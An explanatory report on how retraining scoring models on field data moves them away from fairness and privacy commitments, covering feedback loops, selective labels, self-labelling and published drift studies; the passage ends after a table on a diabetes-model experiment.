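# Drift from fairness and protection commitments in models retrained on field data

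## What is promised, what is retrained and how the two come apart

Organisations use machine-learning models to score people for purposes such as credit, medical risk and welfare checks. Many release a model with promises about the people it affects, for example that its errors will fall about equally on men and women, or that it won't leak anyone's personal data. They then keep updating the model with records gathered while it is in use. Any of these updates can move the model away from a promise without anyone intending it, even if the update makes the model more accurate overall.

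Suppose a company builds a model that estimates a surgical patient's risk of returning to hospital within 30 days. Hospitals use it, and a nurse calls every patient it flags as high-risk. The company promises that, among patients who do return to hospital, the share flagged in advance will differ by no more than 5 percentage points between two groups, A and B. At release, the shares are 80 percent in group A and 76 percent in group B, so the model is within the limit. Every quarter, the company refits the model on the hospitals' records. A year later, the shares are 86 and 78 percent. The model catches a larger share of these patients in both groups than it did at release, and its overall accuracy is higher, but the company has broken its promise because the gap is now 8 points.

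Real models are updated on similar schedules. Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022) report in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* that the American College of Surgeons updates its surgical risk models twice a year, and *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* mentions yearly updates to QRISK, a British score for heart disease risk. Lenders face the same problem. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) sketches a credit model that passes a fairness audit at launch. Six months later, after a retraining or a change in the mix of applicants, its accuracy is steady, but the gap in approval rates is wide enough that it would have blocked the launch. The lender gets no alert because its dashboard tracks only accuracy.

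The company in the surgical case is the *developer*, the organisation that builds and updates the model. The hospitals are *field operators*, organisations that run the model on real cases. Running it produces *field data*, the recorded inputs, decisions, outcomes and user feedback. *Retraining* is fitting all or part of the model again on data that include field data.

### Fairness commitments and protection commitments

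A *fairness commitment* is a stated limit on how differently a model may treat named groups or make errors about them. Few are as exact as the one Meta accepted when it settled a US lawsuit over housing advertisements. Meta had to reduce the difference between the audience eligible to see an advertisement and the audience that actually saw it. That difference had to be 10 percent or less for 91.7 percent of the advertisements covered when measured by sex, and for 81.0 percent when measured by estimated race or ethnicity. The figures come from the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*.

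Amsterdam made a different kind of fairness commitment for a model that selected welfare applications for investigation. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the city decided that wrongly flagged people should make up the same share of every group. It reasoned that an investigation without cause does harm, and that no group should bear more of that harm than another.

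A *protection commitment* is a stated promise to shield people from a specific harm. Amsterdam made one too, in its Dutch Algorithm Register entry *Researchworthiness*, which rules out automated decisions and has an enforcement employee check each flagged application before a colleague investigates it. Google's promise about Gboard, its phone keyboard, concerns privacy. Google trains Gboard's language models by federated learning, which leaves the typed text on people's phones. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023) reports that all new training tasks of this kind for production features must also satisfy differential privacy. In Google's version of differential privacy, adding or removing everything one user contributed must make no statistically noticeable difference to the trained model.

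Google's protection commitment applies to the training itself, so every new run has to meet it. Amsterdam's applies to the staff, so a retrained model that flagged twice as many blameless applicants would not formally break the city's promise, but the staff would have twice as many mistakes to catch.

A commitment covers a model for as long as it is in use, but the evidence that the commitment is being met always concerns one version. Relman Colfax, the law firm that monitored fair lending at the online lender Upstart, encountered this problem in 2022. It had tested a recent version of Upstart's model and identified what would probably have been a workable, less discriminatory alternative. Upstart updated the model before the firm finished its analysis, so the firm could no longer recommend that alternative. It instead asked Upstart to apply the same methods to its existing model and to future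 updates.

### Four measures from one table

Suppose the developer of the surgical model checks it at release on 1,000 patients from each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Readmitted and flagged (true positives) | 160 | 76 |
| Readmitted, not flagged (false negatives) | 40 | 24 |
| Not readmitted, but flagged (false positives) | 80 | 108 |
| Not readmitted, not flagged (true negatives) | 720 | 792 |

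Four measures follow from these counts. The difference between the groups on any one of them is a *fairness gap*.

| Measure | Calculation | Group A | Group B | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | flagged ÷ all patients | 240/1,000 = 24.0% | 184/1,000 = 18.4% | 5.6 |
| True positive rate | flagged and readmitted ÷ all readmitted | 160/200 = 80.0% | 76/100 = 76.0% | 4.0 |
| False positive rate | flagged but not readmitted ÷ all not readmitted | 80/800 = 10.0% | 108/900 = 12.0% | 2.0 |
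| Precision | flagged and readmitted ÷ all flagged | 160/240 = 66.7% | 76/184 = 41.3% | 25.4 |

So the same model on the same day has a gap of 2 points or 25, depending on the measure. Most of the precision gap comes from the groups' different readmission rates rather than from the model's errors. One in five patients in group A returns to hospital, compared with one in ten in group B. If the model had the same error rates for group B as for group A, it would flag 80 of group B's 100 readmitted patients and 90 of the other 900, and its precision for group B would still be only 47 percent.

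This is an instance of a general result that Ferrara (2026) sets out in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*. Equalised odds means that true and false positive rates are equal across groups. When outcome rates differ between groups, a model cannot satisfy equalised odds and also give its predictions the same meaning in every group, except in highly restrictive cases.

Fairness measures also gave conflicting results for Amsterdam's first model on real data. The model flagged 53 percent of non-Dutch applicants and 35 percent of Dutch ones, with false positive rates of 44 percent for non-Dutch applicants and 26 percent for Dutch ones. But its flags were correct more often for non-Dutch applicants (67 percent) than for Dutch ones (60 percent), so someone who quoted only this measure, precision, could have argued that the model was harder on the Dutch. A commitment to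 "fairness" is therefore nearly untestable unless it names a measure.

### Kinds of update

An *update* is any change to a deployed model. Full retraining fits the model again on every record gathered so far, while retraining on the latest batch uses only a recent window of records. *Adaptive Learning Strategies for AoA-Based Outdoor Localization* (2026), a study of radio positioning, calls these *cumulative* and *buffer* retraining. The loan-risk experiments in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) include a three-year window that moves forward each year, so the model for 2015 trains on loans issued from 2012 to 2014. Developers sometimes also add new inputs, as they did when QRISK2 became QRISK3.

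*Recalibration* is a gentler change that leaves the fitted model alone and adjusts its output scores to match observed outcomes. If the surgical model predicts that 12 percent of a quarter's patients will return and only 9 percent do, the simplest recalibration lowers every score by the same amount on the log-odds scale. Linear recalibration can also spread out or compress the scores, and more flexible methods can make nonlinear adjustments. A common shift keeps patients in the same order of risk, but if the cut-off for a nurse's call stays the same, some patients drop off the list. One group may lose a larger share of its patients than the other because more of them had scores just above the cut-off.

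The last kind of update changes the cut-off. Amsterdam's model sent applications for investigation if they scored above 0.56. If the city had raised the cut-off to 0.60, no applicant's score would have changed, but fewer people would have faced investigation, and all four measures could have shifted for every group. Field operators cannot always make even these small changes themselves, because a vendor's licence may forbid local recalibration and retraining, as Davis, Walsh and Matheny point out.

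### Kinds of change in the data

The cases that reach the model also change. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) reports the consensus of an expert group that the UK medicines regulator convened, and groups such shifts by what has changed.

The inputs may change (*covariate drift*). In one cited breast-screening evaluation, a software update to the mammography equipment slightly altered the images, and the recall rate of the AI system reading them tripled, although the system itself had not changed.

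Outcome rates may change (*target drift*), as rates of pneumonia did during the COVID-19 pandemic. The effect on fairness depends on the measure, and Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, work out how. Write *p* for the outcome rate in a group, TPR for its true positive rate and FPR for its false positive rate. Then:

selection rate = *p* × TPR + (1 − *p*) × FPR

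precision = (*p* × TPR) ÷ selection rate

Suppose that group A's readmission rate rises from 20 to 30 percent and nothing else changes. The two error rates stay at 80 and 10 percent, because each is measured among patients with the same outcome. The selection rate rises from 24 to 31 percent, which widens the gap with group B from 5.6 points to 12.6. The precision gap grows from 25 points to 36. A promise to keep selection rates within 6 points of each other would have held at release but would now fail, even though the model has not changed. The promise about true positive rates would still hold. Asiaee and Aryan also prove that, except in special cases, a model with any predictive value cannot keep selection rates equal under two different sets of outcome rates.

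All this assumes that, within each group, readmitted patients resemble earlier readmitted patients in the data the model uses, and that the same holds for patients who were not readmitted. Asiaee and Aryan think this is most plausible when only the underlying risk has changed. The assumption would be risky for a hospital that had also started operating on sicker people.

Finally, the relation between inputs and outcomes may change (*concept drift*). For example, the same blood test result can lead to a different diagnosis after diagnostic criteria are revised. Older training records then reflect a relation that no longer holds. In *When the Past Misleads*, Yao, Tang and colleagues (2025) studied predictions of student retention using 12 years of records from 23 US community colleges. Adding older records made predictions worse, and shifts in this relation were a key reason. Fairness suffered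 when marginalised groups' data had shifted in a different pattern from their peers'.

Rotalinti and colleagues also classify a change of threshold as a form of concept drift. But it makes more sense to count the change as an update, because it happens only when someone makes it.

### Drift without an update, and drift because of one

*Fairness drift* is a change in a fairness gap over time, whether or not the model is updated. In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) trace it to data that shift differently across groups and to the updating process itself. These two sources are easy to confuse because a regularly updated model is subject to both at once.

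House valuations in Cook County, Illinois, show that drift can occur without an update, and that it can move towards a commitment as well as away from it. The county assessor values homes for property tax and keeps the values in force for three years. In *Fairness Drift*, Liu (2026) measured how steeply the ratio of assessed value to sale price fell from cheap homes to expensive ones. This slope is zero when both are assessed at the same fraction of their price. In the southern suburbs it was −0.46 in 2017, so owners of cheap homes were paying too much tax. It then moved to −0.38 while the 2017 values were still in force. Prices had risen fastest in the cheapest neighbourhoods, which made the unchanged values less unfair.

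Davis and colleagues compared frozen surgical risk models with versions updated by recalibration, using patients of the US veterans' health system. In the frozen pneumonia model, calibration (how closely predicted risks match observed rates) got worse for men and held steady for women, so the gap between the sexes narrowed. Recalibration helped men more than women, and in later years the updated model had a wider gap than the frozen one. Someone who compared only the gaps would have preferred the frozen model, even though its gap had narrowed because its predictions for men got worse.

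A developer can separate the two sources by keeping the release version and scoring the same new cases with both models. Suppose the company in the surgical case does this at the end of its year. The gap at release was 4 points. On the latest patients, the release version has a gap of 5 points and the updated model a gap of 8. One point of the rise therefore came from changes in patients and hospitals, and the other three came from the updates.

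Ceross and Zhu (2026), in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, turn this comparison into a formal measure. In each reporting period they take the absolute gap of the updated model, subtract the absolute gap of the frozen one, and average the differences over all periods:

*D* = (1/*T*) × Σ ( |gap of updated model| − |gap of frozen model| )

where *T* is the number of periods. A negative *D* means that updating has, on average, made the gap smaller. Because it is an average, a good spring can hide a bad autumn. It also cannot tell a gain for one group from a loss for the other: an update that cut group A's true positive rate from 80 to 76 percent would close the gap in the surgical case completely and help no one. Ceross and Zhu therefore want each group's own rates reported beside it.

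They also caution that the comparison alone no longer shows how the update affected patients when the model's decisions change the outcomes. For example, if a nurse's call keeps a patient out of hospital, the case is recorded as a false alarm.

Even without that complication, the comparison needs old versions of the model and reliable outcomes, which different organisations usually hold. The developer has the training data and every past version, but knows only the outcomes that field operators record and pass on. The field operator sees the people and the outcomes, but may not know that the model has changed. According to *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), providers of hosted language models can alter or replace a model without changing its name, and announce this, if at all, in documentation that they can edit at any time.

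## How retraining on field data moves a model away from its commitments

Scoring the same cases with the release version and the updated one shows how much of a gap the updates have caused, but not how they caused it. The developer needs to know the cause because the wrong fix can make the gap worse. More field data will shrink a gap that comes from having too few records of one group, but can widen one that comes from a model training on its own labels.

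### Averages that favour the larger group

Training normally picks the version of a model with the lowest average *loss*, a penalty for poor predictions. Every record counts equally, so a group that supplies 90 percent of the records has 90 percent of the weight. Suppose group A supplies 90 percent of the field data and group B the rest, and a model errs on 10 percent of A's cases and 14 percent of B's, for an overall error rate of 10.4 percent. If retraining produces a version that errs on 9 percent of A's cases and 18 percent of B's, the overall rate falls to 9.9 percent. The new version is better by the usual standard, but the gap between the groups has grown from 4 percentage points to 9.

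This happens even when every record is accurate, if the inputs predict outcomes differently in the two groups and the model cannot fit both. Retraining causes the problem when a developer trains the first version on a balanced set of records and then switches to whatever the field operators send.

Retraining can also widen the imbalance. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of voice assistants, which work better for native speakers than for non-native ones. If non-native speakers stop using the product, the next version trains on even fewer of their recordings. *Fairness Feedback Loops* (Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot, 2024) calls this *disparity amplification* and credits the idea to Hashimoto and colleagues (2018). In the example above, a developer who minimises average error will accept up to 9 extra points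 of error in group B for every point taken off group A's. Once half of group B has left, the developer will accept up to 18.

A developer can suspect this mechanism when overall accuracy improves while one group's error rate rises or its share of the records falls. To confirm it, the developer can refit the model on the same data but give each group equal total weight. If the gap in error rates closes, optimizing for average error caused it. Users who have already left are harder to detect, because the remaining data includes only users for whom the product works tolerably well.

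### Selective labels

*Selective labels* are outcomes that can be observed only if an earlier decision allowed it. Pagan and colleagues list the standard examples: employers see the work only of people they hired, lenders see repayment only from people who got a loan, and police record crime only where they patrol. The surgical company mostly avoids this problem because hospitals record a readmission whether or not the model flagged the patient.

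A lender's field data can also leave a model's errors uncorrected, because it records repayment only for approved applicants. Suppose the model predicts that certain applicants in group B have a 70 percent chance of repaying, when the true figure is 90 percent, and the lender requires 80. The lender refuses them and never sees whether they would have repaid, so the next training set contains no evidence that the estimate was too low. If the model instead predicts 90 percent for people whose true chance is 70, the lender approves them, three in ten default, and the next version corrects the mistake.

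Retraining corrects errors that favoured an applicant but not errors that went against one. If the first model was too harsh on group B more often than on group A, the gap between the groups can widen with each update because the model improves elsewhere, even though it makes no new mistakes about group B.

The missing outcomes also make it harder to check whether the model still meets the commitment. A lender's true positive rate is the share of creditworthy applicants it approves, but the lender doesn't know which of the applicants it refused were creditworthy. A large difference between groups in the share of cases with a known outcome is one warning sign. The lender can find out more by approving a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse. If those in group B repay more often than predicted and those in group A do not, selective labels have kept an error in the predictions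 for group B from being corrected.

### Feedback loops

A *feedback loop* occurs when a model's decisions shape the data used to train its successor. Selective labels are one cause. The loop gets stronger when the model uses the number of records as evidence.

Suppose a city inspects businesses in two districts, North and South, and 10 percent of businesses in each are breaking the rules. The city starts with 600 inspections in North and 400 in South. Inspectors find 60 violations in North and 40 in South, so the recorded violations match the split of inspections even though both districts have the same violation rate. The city then retrains its model on the latest batch of records and uses it to divide the next 1,000 inspections. The table compares two rules for dividing them.

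| Retrainings | Inspections in North, in proportion to records | Inspections in North, by the square of records | Ratio of North to South under the square rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 600 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 600 | 692 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 600 | 835 | 5.1 |
| 3 | 600 | 962 | 25.6 |

Under the proportional rule, no amount of further data will change the original split, even if it began as an accident or as prejudice. Under the square rule, South has almost no inspections after three retrainings. No city would write down a square rule, but any policy that concentrates inspectors on the top-ranked district has a similar effect. PredPol, a program for planning police patrols, is an example. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) describes how the program sends officers each day to the areas with the highest predicted rates and how whatever they discover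 there goes back into the system.

Ensign and colleagues analyse the mathematics using an urn of red and black balls, with one colour for each of two areas. Each day an officer draws a ball, visits the area of that colour and returns the ball. If the officer discovers a crime, they add another ball of that colour. The analysis makes assumptions that favour the police, namely that officers find crime at its true rate and that the model uses only counts.

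If the two areas have equal crime rates, the long-run share of visits to the red area is a random draw from a beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting numbers of red and black balls. With 6 red and 4 black balls, the share averages 60 percent, with a standard deviation of about 15 points. With 600 and 400, the average is the same, but the standard deviation is only 1.5 points. A large archive of skewed records therefore makes the skew more likely to persist than a small one does.

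Even the proportional rule is unstable when violation rates differ. If 10 percent of businesses in North and 11 percent in South are breaking the rules, the city should send 48 percent of its inspectors to North and 52 percent to South. But each retraining multiplies the ratio of South's inspections to North's by 1.1. South overtakes North at the fifth retraining, and by the fiftieth it has about 99 percent of all inspections. Ensign and colleagues prove an equivalent result for their urn model, where rates of 10 and 11 percent lead to all visits going to the second area.

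Records that don't depend on patrols, such as calls from residents, weaken the feedback loop but don't eliminate it. Ensign and colleagues simulated two areas of Oakland, California, using estimates of drug use as the true crime rate. The area with more crime should have received 56.7 percent of patrols. When the model counted only crimes that officers discovered, that area ended up with all the patrols. If the model gave equal weight to residents' reports, the area's share would be about 60 percent by their formula. This large improvement assumes that residents report crime at its true rate regardless of where police patrol, which Ensign and colleagues suspect is too optimistic.

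The city can recognise this loop by dividing violations by inspections. In the first example, North has 50% more violations than South, but inspectors find a violation in one of every ten visits in both. If the gap between the totals grows while the rate per inspection stays level, the model is tracking where inspectors go.

### Training on the model's own labels

Human labels are expensive, so developers sometimes have the current model label new cases and then train its successor on them. It also happens by accident. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, describe a photo-tagging model whose users accept its automatic tags and post the pictures online, where the developer later collects them as training data. (User ratings can carry a model's influence into its training data too, since people rate only what the model has shown them.)

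In one example, a model tags pictures of women in healthcare who could be either nurses or doctors. The training data contain twice as many nurses as doctors, and nothing in the pictures tells them apart, so the most accurate policy is to tag them all "nurse". Adding 300 pictures tagged this way to an original 300 raises the share of nurses in the data from 67 to 83 percent, which strengthens the next model's bias toward "nurse". A model that tagged a random two-thirds of the pictures "nurse" would be less accurate, but the share would stay at 67 percent.

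Taori and Hashimoto prove a limit on how far this can go. By bias they mean a statistic of the model's output, such as how often it predicts "female", compared with the same statistic in the original human-labelled data. Let *δ* be the most by which a newly trained model's bias can be expected to differ from that of its own training set. Each round adds *m* cases with human labels and *k* with labels from the model. Then, after any number of rounds:

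expected shift in bias ≤ ((*m* + *k*) ÷ *m*) × *δ*

If the model supplies 80 percent of the new labels, the multiplier is 5, so a *δ* of 2 points allows a total shift of 10 points. If it supplies half, the multiplier is 2 and the same *δ* allows a shift of 4 points. Without human labels, there is no limit. The proof assumes that new cases keep coming from the same population, that the human labels keep their original quality, and that *δ* does not grow as the data accumulate. The first assumption fails if users leave or if inspectors go where the model sends them.

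The shift in predictions was tiny in one experiment and large in another. In the first, researchers trained an image classifier on data in which half the pictures were of dogs, then retrained it 90 times. With the model supplying 80 percent of new labels, the share of pictures it called dogs rose by 0.8 points, while its accuracy rose by 1.6 points. In the second experiment, a model labelled the people in pictures of various activities. For activities where most of the people were women, the human labels were 70 percent female. The model predicted "female" 90 percent of the time after its first training and 97 percent after 16 rounds, so 20 of the 27 points of that shift came before any retraining. For activities dominated by men, the model's predictions shifted towards "male", so an average over all activities could have hidden much of the change.

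The limit is also less reliable in practice than in theory, because a developer has to estimate *δ*. Taori and Hashimoto estimated it from the first model's error, which can give too low a value. In an experiment, a language model generated text by searching for the most likely wording, and its average number of quotation marks (a crude measure of repetition) rose from 2.5 to 5.7, exceeding the predicted limit.

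Wyllie and colleagues trained a chain of classifiers, each on its predecessors' labels, and found that accuracy, fairness and the representation of minority groups all declined, even when the original data were unbiased. In an experiment with face images where earlier models produced both the pictures and the labels, accuracy fell by 15 percent and the minority group disappeared from the data. They reduced the harm by filling each training batch with equal numbers of records from every combination of group and label. However, this method uses the few minority records repeatedly, so any wrong labels among them do more damage.

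In the newest study, *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) trained a small language model on 27,752 human-written biographies, had it write new ones, retrained it on those and repeated the cycle for five rounds. After each round they tested how well it identified people's professions from real biographies, and computed an index of the gap between men's and women's true positive rates across 28 professions. When the model wrote its biographies by continuing the openings of real ones, the index rose from 13.2 to 19.4.

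Over the same five rounds, the model's *perplexity*, a measure of how badly it predicts a text, improved from 16.1 to 10.6. This exaggerates the contrast, because perplexity was measured on each round's training text, and a model's own writing is easy for it to predict. Its score on a general knowledge test is a better comparison, and it declined later than fairness did. After one round the score had barely moved (from 42.1 to 42.0 percent), while the index had already reached 15.8. By the fifth round the score had fallen to 32.1 percent.

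In a second variant, the model wrote whole biographies after seeing three real examples. The index rose to 18.8 by the second round, then fell to 13.5. This was hardly a recovery, because the knowledge score had dropped to 24.6 percent, about the level of guessing, and the model was identifying fewer professions correctly. The gap probably narrowed because the model was performing poorly for both sexes.

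Developers can easily miss that a model is being trained on its own labels, because the test set may contain the same labels. Wyllie and colleagues found that developers who are unaware of the shift this causes will overestimate both accuracy and fairness. The telltale sign is that each new version agrees well with its predecessor but less and less with fresh human labels.

### When applicants adapt as well

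People may also change their behaviour in response to the model. *Automating Data Annotation under Strategic Human Agents* (Xie and Zhang, 2024) studies a college that retrains its admissions model every year on a few cases labelled by humans and many labelled by the previous model. Applicants know the previous year's model and improve their applications enough to pass it. The improvement is genuine and makes them more likely to be qualified, but the model labels everyone who passes as qualified, including some who are not. The share of positive labels in the training data therefore grows each year, and the college admits a larger share of applicants. If human labels are scarce enough, it eventually admits everyone.

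Xie and Zhang then add a second group and measure unfairness as the difference between the two groups' admission rates. The groups are identical, except that the human labellers favour one of them, and the college trains a separate model for each. In one result, unfairness first falls and then rises over rounds of retraining, but this depends on how the college retrains.

If the college retrains both models in the way just described, the disfavoured group stays behind until every applicant is admitted. The college could instead assign labels by chance, so that an applicant with an estimated 70 percent chance of being qualified gets a positive label 70 percent of the time. This keeps admission rates steady, and using it for both groups leaves the gap unchanged in the long run. The gap shrinks and then grows again only if the college assigns labels by chance for the favoured group and keeps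 the first method for the disfavoured group. The disfavoured group's admission rate then rises until it passes the favoured group's. In one simulation the gap was smallest at the fifth retraining, so a college that checked only in that year would have found near-perfect parity and missed the gap reopening in the other direction.

### Interventions that work

A model that helps prevent harm removes evidence that the harm was likely. Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, give the example of a drug that raises the risk of an emergency admission. A risk score reflects this, doctors take patients off the drug, and fewer of them are admitted. A new score fitted to the original prescriptions and these outcomes will underestimate the drug's danger. The "bias" in their title is this kind of error in estimated risk, not a gap between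 groups.

Repeated retraining can make the scores swing. Suppose some patients would have a 40 percent risk of readmission without help, and doctors do more for patients with higher scores, so that each point of score lowers the risk by half a percentage point. The first model, fitted before anyone acts on it, gives these patients a score of 40. Doctors respond and the risk falls to 20 percent, so the next model gives them a score of 20. Doctors then do less, and the risk rises to 30 percent. The scores run 40, 20, 30, 25, 27.5 and eventually settle near 26.7.

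If a hospital uses a fixed cut-off, the model's scores may never settle. Suppose a nurse calls everyone who scores above 30, and a call reduces some patients' risk from 40 to 15. Their scores then alternate between 40 and 15 each time the model is retrained, so every second version leaves them without a call.

Liley and colleagues prove that when responses to the score are smooth, which excludes a fixed cut-off, there is exactly one score at which the prediction matches the risk that results from acting on it. Successive scores converge on that value if treatment and risk both respond gradually enough. If raising the score by one point near that value lowers the resulting risk by a point or more, the scores end up alternating between two values.

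They assume here that every model fits its data perfectly and trains only on the latest period, that each period brings new patients, that higher scores always bring more treatment, and that nothing else changes. Real hospitals won't meet all of these assumptions, but the direction of the error doesn't depend on meeting them exactly. Even a settled score can mislead. The 26.7 in the example is the risk for patients who receive the treatment that a score of 26.7 prompts, and anyone who read it as the risk without treatment would underestimate that risk by 13 points.

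This becomes a fairness problem when the intervention works better for one group. Mishler and Dalmasso (2022), in *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed*, show that error rates and precision can diverge between groups once decisions change outcomes, even if the people do not change. Selection rates are unaffected, since they don't depend on outcomes.

At release, the surgical company's model flagged 160 of the 200 patients in group A who would return to hospital, and 76 of 100 in group B. Suppose the nurses' calls now prevent half of the readmissions among flagged patients in group A and a quarter in group B. In group A, 80 flagged patients still return, as do the 40 that the model missed, so the true positive rate falls from 80 to 67 percent. In group B, 57 flagged patients and 24 missed ones return, so the rate falls from 76 to 70 percent. Group A benefited more from the calls, but by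 this measure the model now appears to serve it worse than group B. If the company retrains on these records, the new version will estimate the risk for group A's flagged patients at half of what it would be without a call, and may drop many of them from the list.

One sign that a model's use has changed the data it is retrained on is that recorded risk falls only among the people who received help. Another is that scores rise and fall from one version to the next. A hospital could determine whether this has happened by never showing staff the scores for a small group of patients, which is one of the remedies that Liley and colleagues discuss. Some of those patients would then miss a call that might have kept them well.

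### Lost corrections

Developers who find a bias before release often correct it in the code that prepares the data or turns scores into decisions, rather than in the model itself. They may give some records more weight, drop records that reflect past practice, or set a different cut-off for each group. If the retraining code leaves the correction out, the new version reflects whatever patterns are in the raw records. A correction can also become outdated, for instance when a developer applies cut-offs chosen for the old scores to a model that scores people differently.

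Measurements of how often this happens are hard to find, but the remedy Ensign and colleagues propose for predictive policing shows the kind of correction someone could lose. They drop each discovered incident with a probability equal to the share of patrols its area received. In the first inspection example, the city would drop 60 percent of North's 60 violations and 40 percent of South's 40. That leaves 24 in each, so the next round of inspections splits evenly, as it should. The filter requires no change to the prediction software. When Ensign and colleagues added it to a simulation of PredPol, the predictions fluctuated around the right split. Without it, they had varied wildly from run to run.

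The city has to apply the filter to every new batch, but the effect of leaving it out may not be visible at first. Suppose the true violation rates are 10 percent in North and 11 percent in South, inspections are split evenly, and someone leaves the filter out of the next retraining. Inspectors find 50 violations in North and 55 in South, so the city moves to 476 inspections in North and 524 in South. This is the correct split, and the filter would have produced the same one. But without the filter, the ratio of South's inspections to North's then grows by 10 percent with every retraining.

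A missing weight or cut-off is usually easier to notice, because the gap jumps in a single update to roughly what it was before the correction. The release version, scored on the same cases, shows no such jump. A developer can confirm the cause by restoring the correction and rerunning the retraining. Catching a missing filter before it does harm, however, requires comparing the old code with the new. A fairness test on the first version trained without the filter would find nothing, and later tests that each tolerate a small loss could keep passing while the losses add up, a problem known as bio-creep.

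A developer that keeps its fairness commitment by faithfully reapplying a correction may still prolong the difference that made the correction necessary. Xie and Zhang consider a college that must admit equal shares of two groups every year, which it does by lowering the admission threshold for the group that would otherwise fall behind. They prove that, if applicants know the threshold accurately enough, this group would still be behind the following year if the college dropped the rule. If the college had never had the rule, the group would in some circumstances have overtaken the other. A likely reason is that a lower threshold gives applicants less incentive to improve.

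### When retraining narrows a gap

Retraining can also bring a model closer to its commitments. The simplest case is a first version trained on too few examples of one group. Suppose a developer starts with 9,500 records from group A and 500 from group B, and field operators then send 5,000 more from each group. Group B's share of the training data rises from 5 to 27.5 percent if the developer retrains on all the data, or to 50 percent if it retrains on only the latest batch.

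The extra records also make the model's estimates more precise, especially for group B, which had so few records before. Random error in an estimate shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of records. Group B has gone from 500 records to 5,500, so its error falls by a factor of 3.3, compared with only 1.2 for group A. Any part of the gap that came from a shortage of data will therefore narrow without any loss to group A.

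This works only if the new records include outcomes for people in group B whatever the model decided about them, and if the labels come from a source other than the model. Pagan and colleagues point out that feedback loops can reduce bias as well as reinforce it. But there is little evidence that field data have filled this kind of gap, and the case for it rests mainly on statistical reasoning.

Whether field data fills the gap depends on why the group was missing. If the developer built the first version at a hospital that happened to have few such patients, records from other hospitals will include them. If earlier decisions turned these people away, or they left because the product was poor, the field data will have the same gap as the original data.

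## How much drift has been measured

Retraining can widen or narrow a fairness gap, and finding out which happens more often requires measurement. Few researchers have followed a model's gaps through several years of updates. The largest study covers surgical patients, but the researchers only recalibrated their models. Most studies of full retraining are much smaller or leave out gaps between groups.

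### Ten years of surgical patients

Davis and colleagues used the records of 1,739,666 operations on US veterans between 2013 and 2023. They fitted three random forests, models that combine many decision trees, to cases from 2013, one each to predict death within 30 days, unplanned return to hospital, and pneumonia. They scored every later case with a frozen version and an updated version of each model. For each quarter, they compared women with men and Black patients with White patients. Other racial groups were too small to analyse.

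The models already had gaps between groups in 2013. They were 9 to 12.5 percentage points more accurate for women than for men. But their true positive rate, the share of actual complications they caught, was lower for women by 14 points in the readmission model and 18 points in the pneumonia model. Accuracy was still higher for women because the models raised fewer false alarms about them. When only one patient in 50 gets pneumonia, accuracy depends almost entirely on how often the model raises a false alarm about the other 49. Gaps in accuracy by race were 2 points or less.

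The researchers updated the models by a fixed procedure. Software tracked calibration across all patients, and when calibration worsened, they used a statistical test to select the mildest change that would help. The options ranged from no change to flexible recalibration. Over ten years, they recalibrated the mortality model twice, the pneumonia model four times and the readmission model six times. The procedure did not take group differences into account, and no update refitted the trees, so the study does not test full retraining.

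| Gap | Frozen model | Recalibrated model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy by sex, readmission | Widened | Stayed near its original size |
| Accuracy by sex, death | Widened | Widened less |
| Accuracy by sex, pneumonia | Widened | Widened about as much |
| Accuracy by race, pneumonia | Widened | Widened too, though accuracy improved for both groups |
| Accuracy by race, readmission | Stable | Stable |
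| Calibration by sex, pneumonia | Narrowed | Stable, but wider than the frozen model's in later years |

Recalibration helped the readmission model most, probably because the readmission rate had fallen from 9.3 percent in 2013 to 7.3 percent in 2023. A frozen model that keeps predicting the old rate flags too many people. Lowering the scores removes false alarms but also some correct flags. The frozen model's true positive rate had risen over the decade, and recalibration pushed it below its 2013 level. If a hospital had promised to catch a certain share of returning patients, the same updates that repaired the accuracy gap could have broken that promise.

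The pneumonia model's accuracy fell for both races, but more for Black patients. It had initially been 1.3 points higher for them, so the gap presumably closed and then reversed. Someone who checked only in the middle years might have concluded that the model was becoming fairer.

Davis and colleagues found that recalibrating the pneumonia model made no detectable difference to the growth of its accuracy gap by sex (p = 0.73 to 0.75). They write in their discussion that updating eased some of the drift, but their results are the better guide. The study is exploratory, and the researchers made many comparisons without correcting for their number, although they did use a stricter significance threshold than usual. They describe drift mainly through graphs and tests for trends, so their evidence is stronger on its direction than on its size.

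### Four ways to update a diabetes model

Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026) tested retraining in *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates*. They used glucose readings from 496 people under 20 with type 1 diabetes, most of them children, to predict which weeks would be high-risk, meaning weeks with more than three episodes of very high blood glucose that each lasted at least three hours.

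The records came from four US datasets. The researchers split each one into six batches by date and kept each participant in a single batch. They compared a model they never retrained with three they retrained after every batch. The first of these three used all the data so far, the second used only the latest batch, and the third used a random sample of all earlier data, about the size of one batch. The table gives the average gap in true positive rates, in percentage points.

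| Groups compared | Never retrained | Latest batch | Random sample | All data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Girls and boys | 21 | 13 | 17 | 16 |
| Older and younger | 16 | 17 | 13 | 12 |
| Caregiver's education, higher and lower | 25 | 20 | 15 | 17 |
| Household income, higher and lower | 19 | 19 | 17 | 17 |

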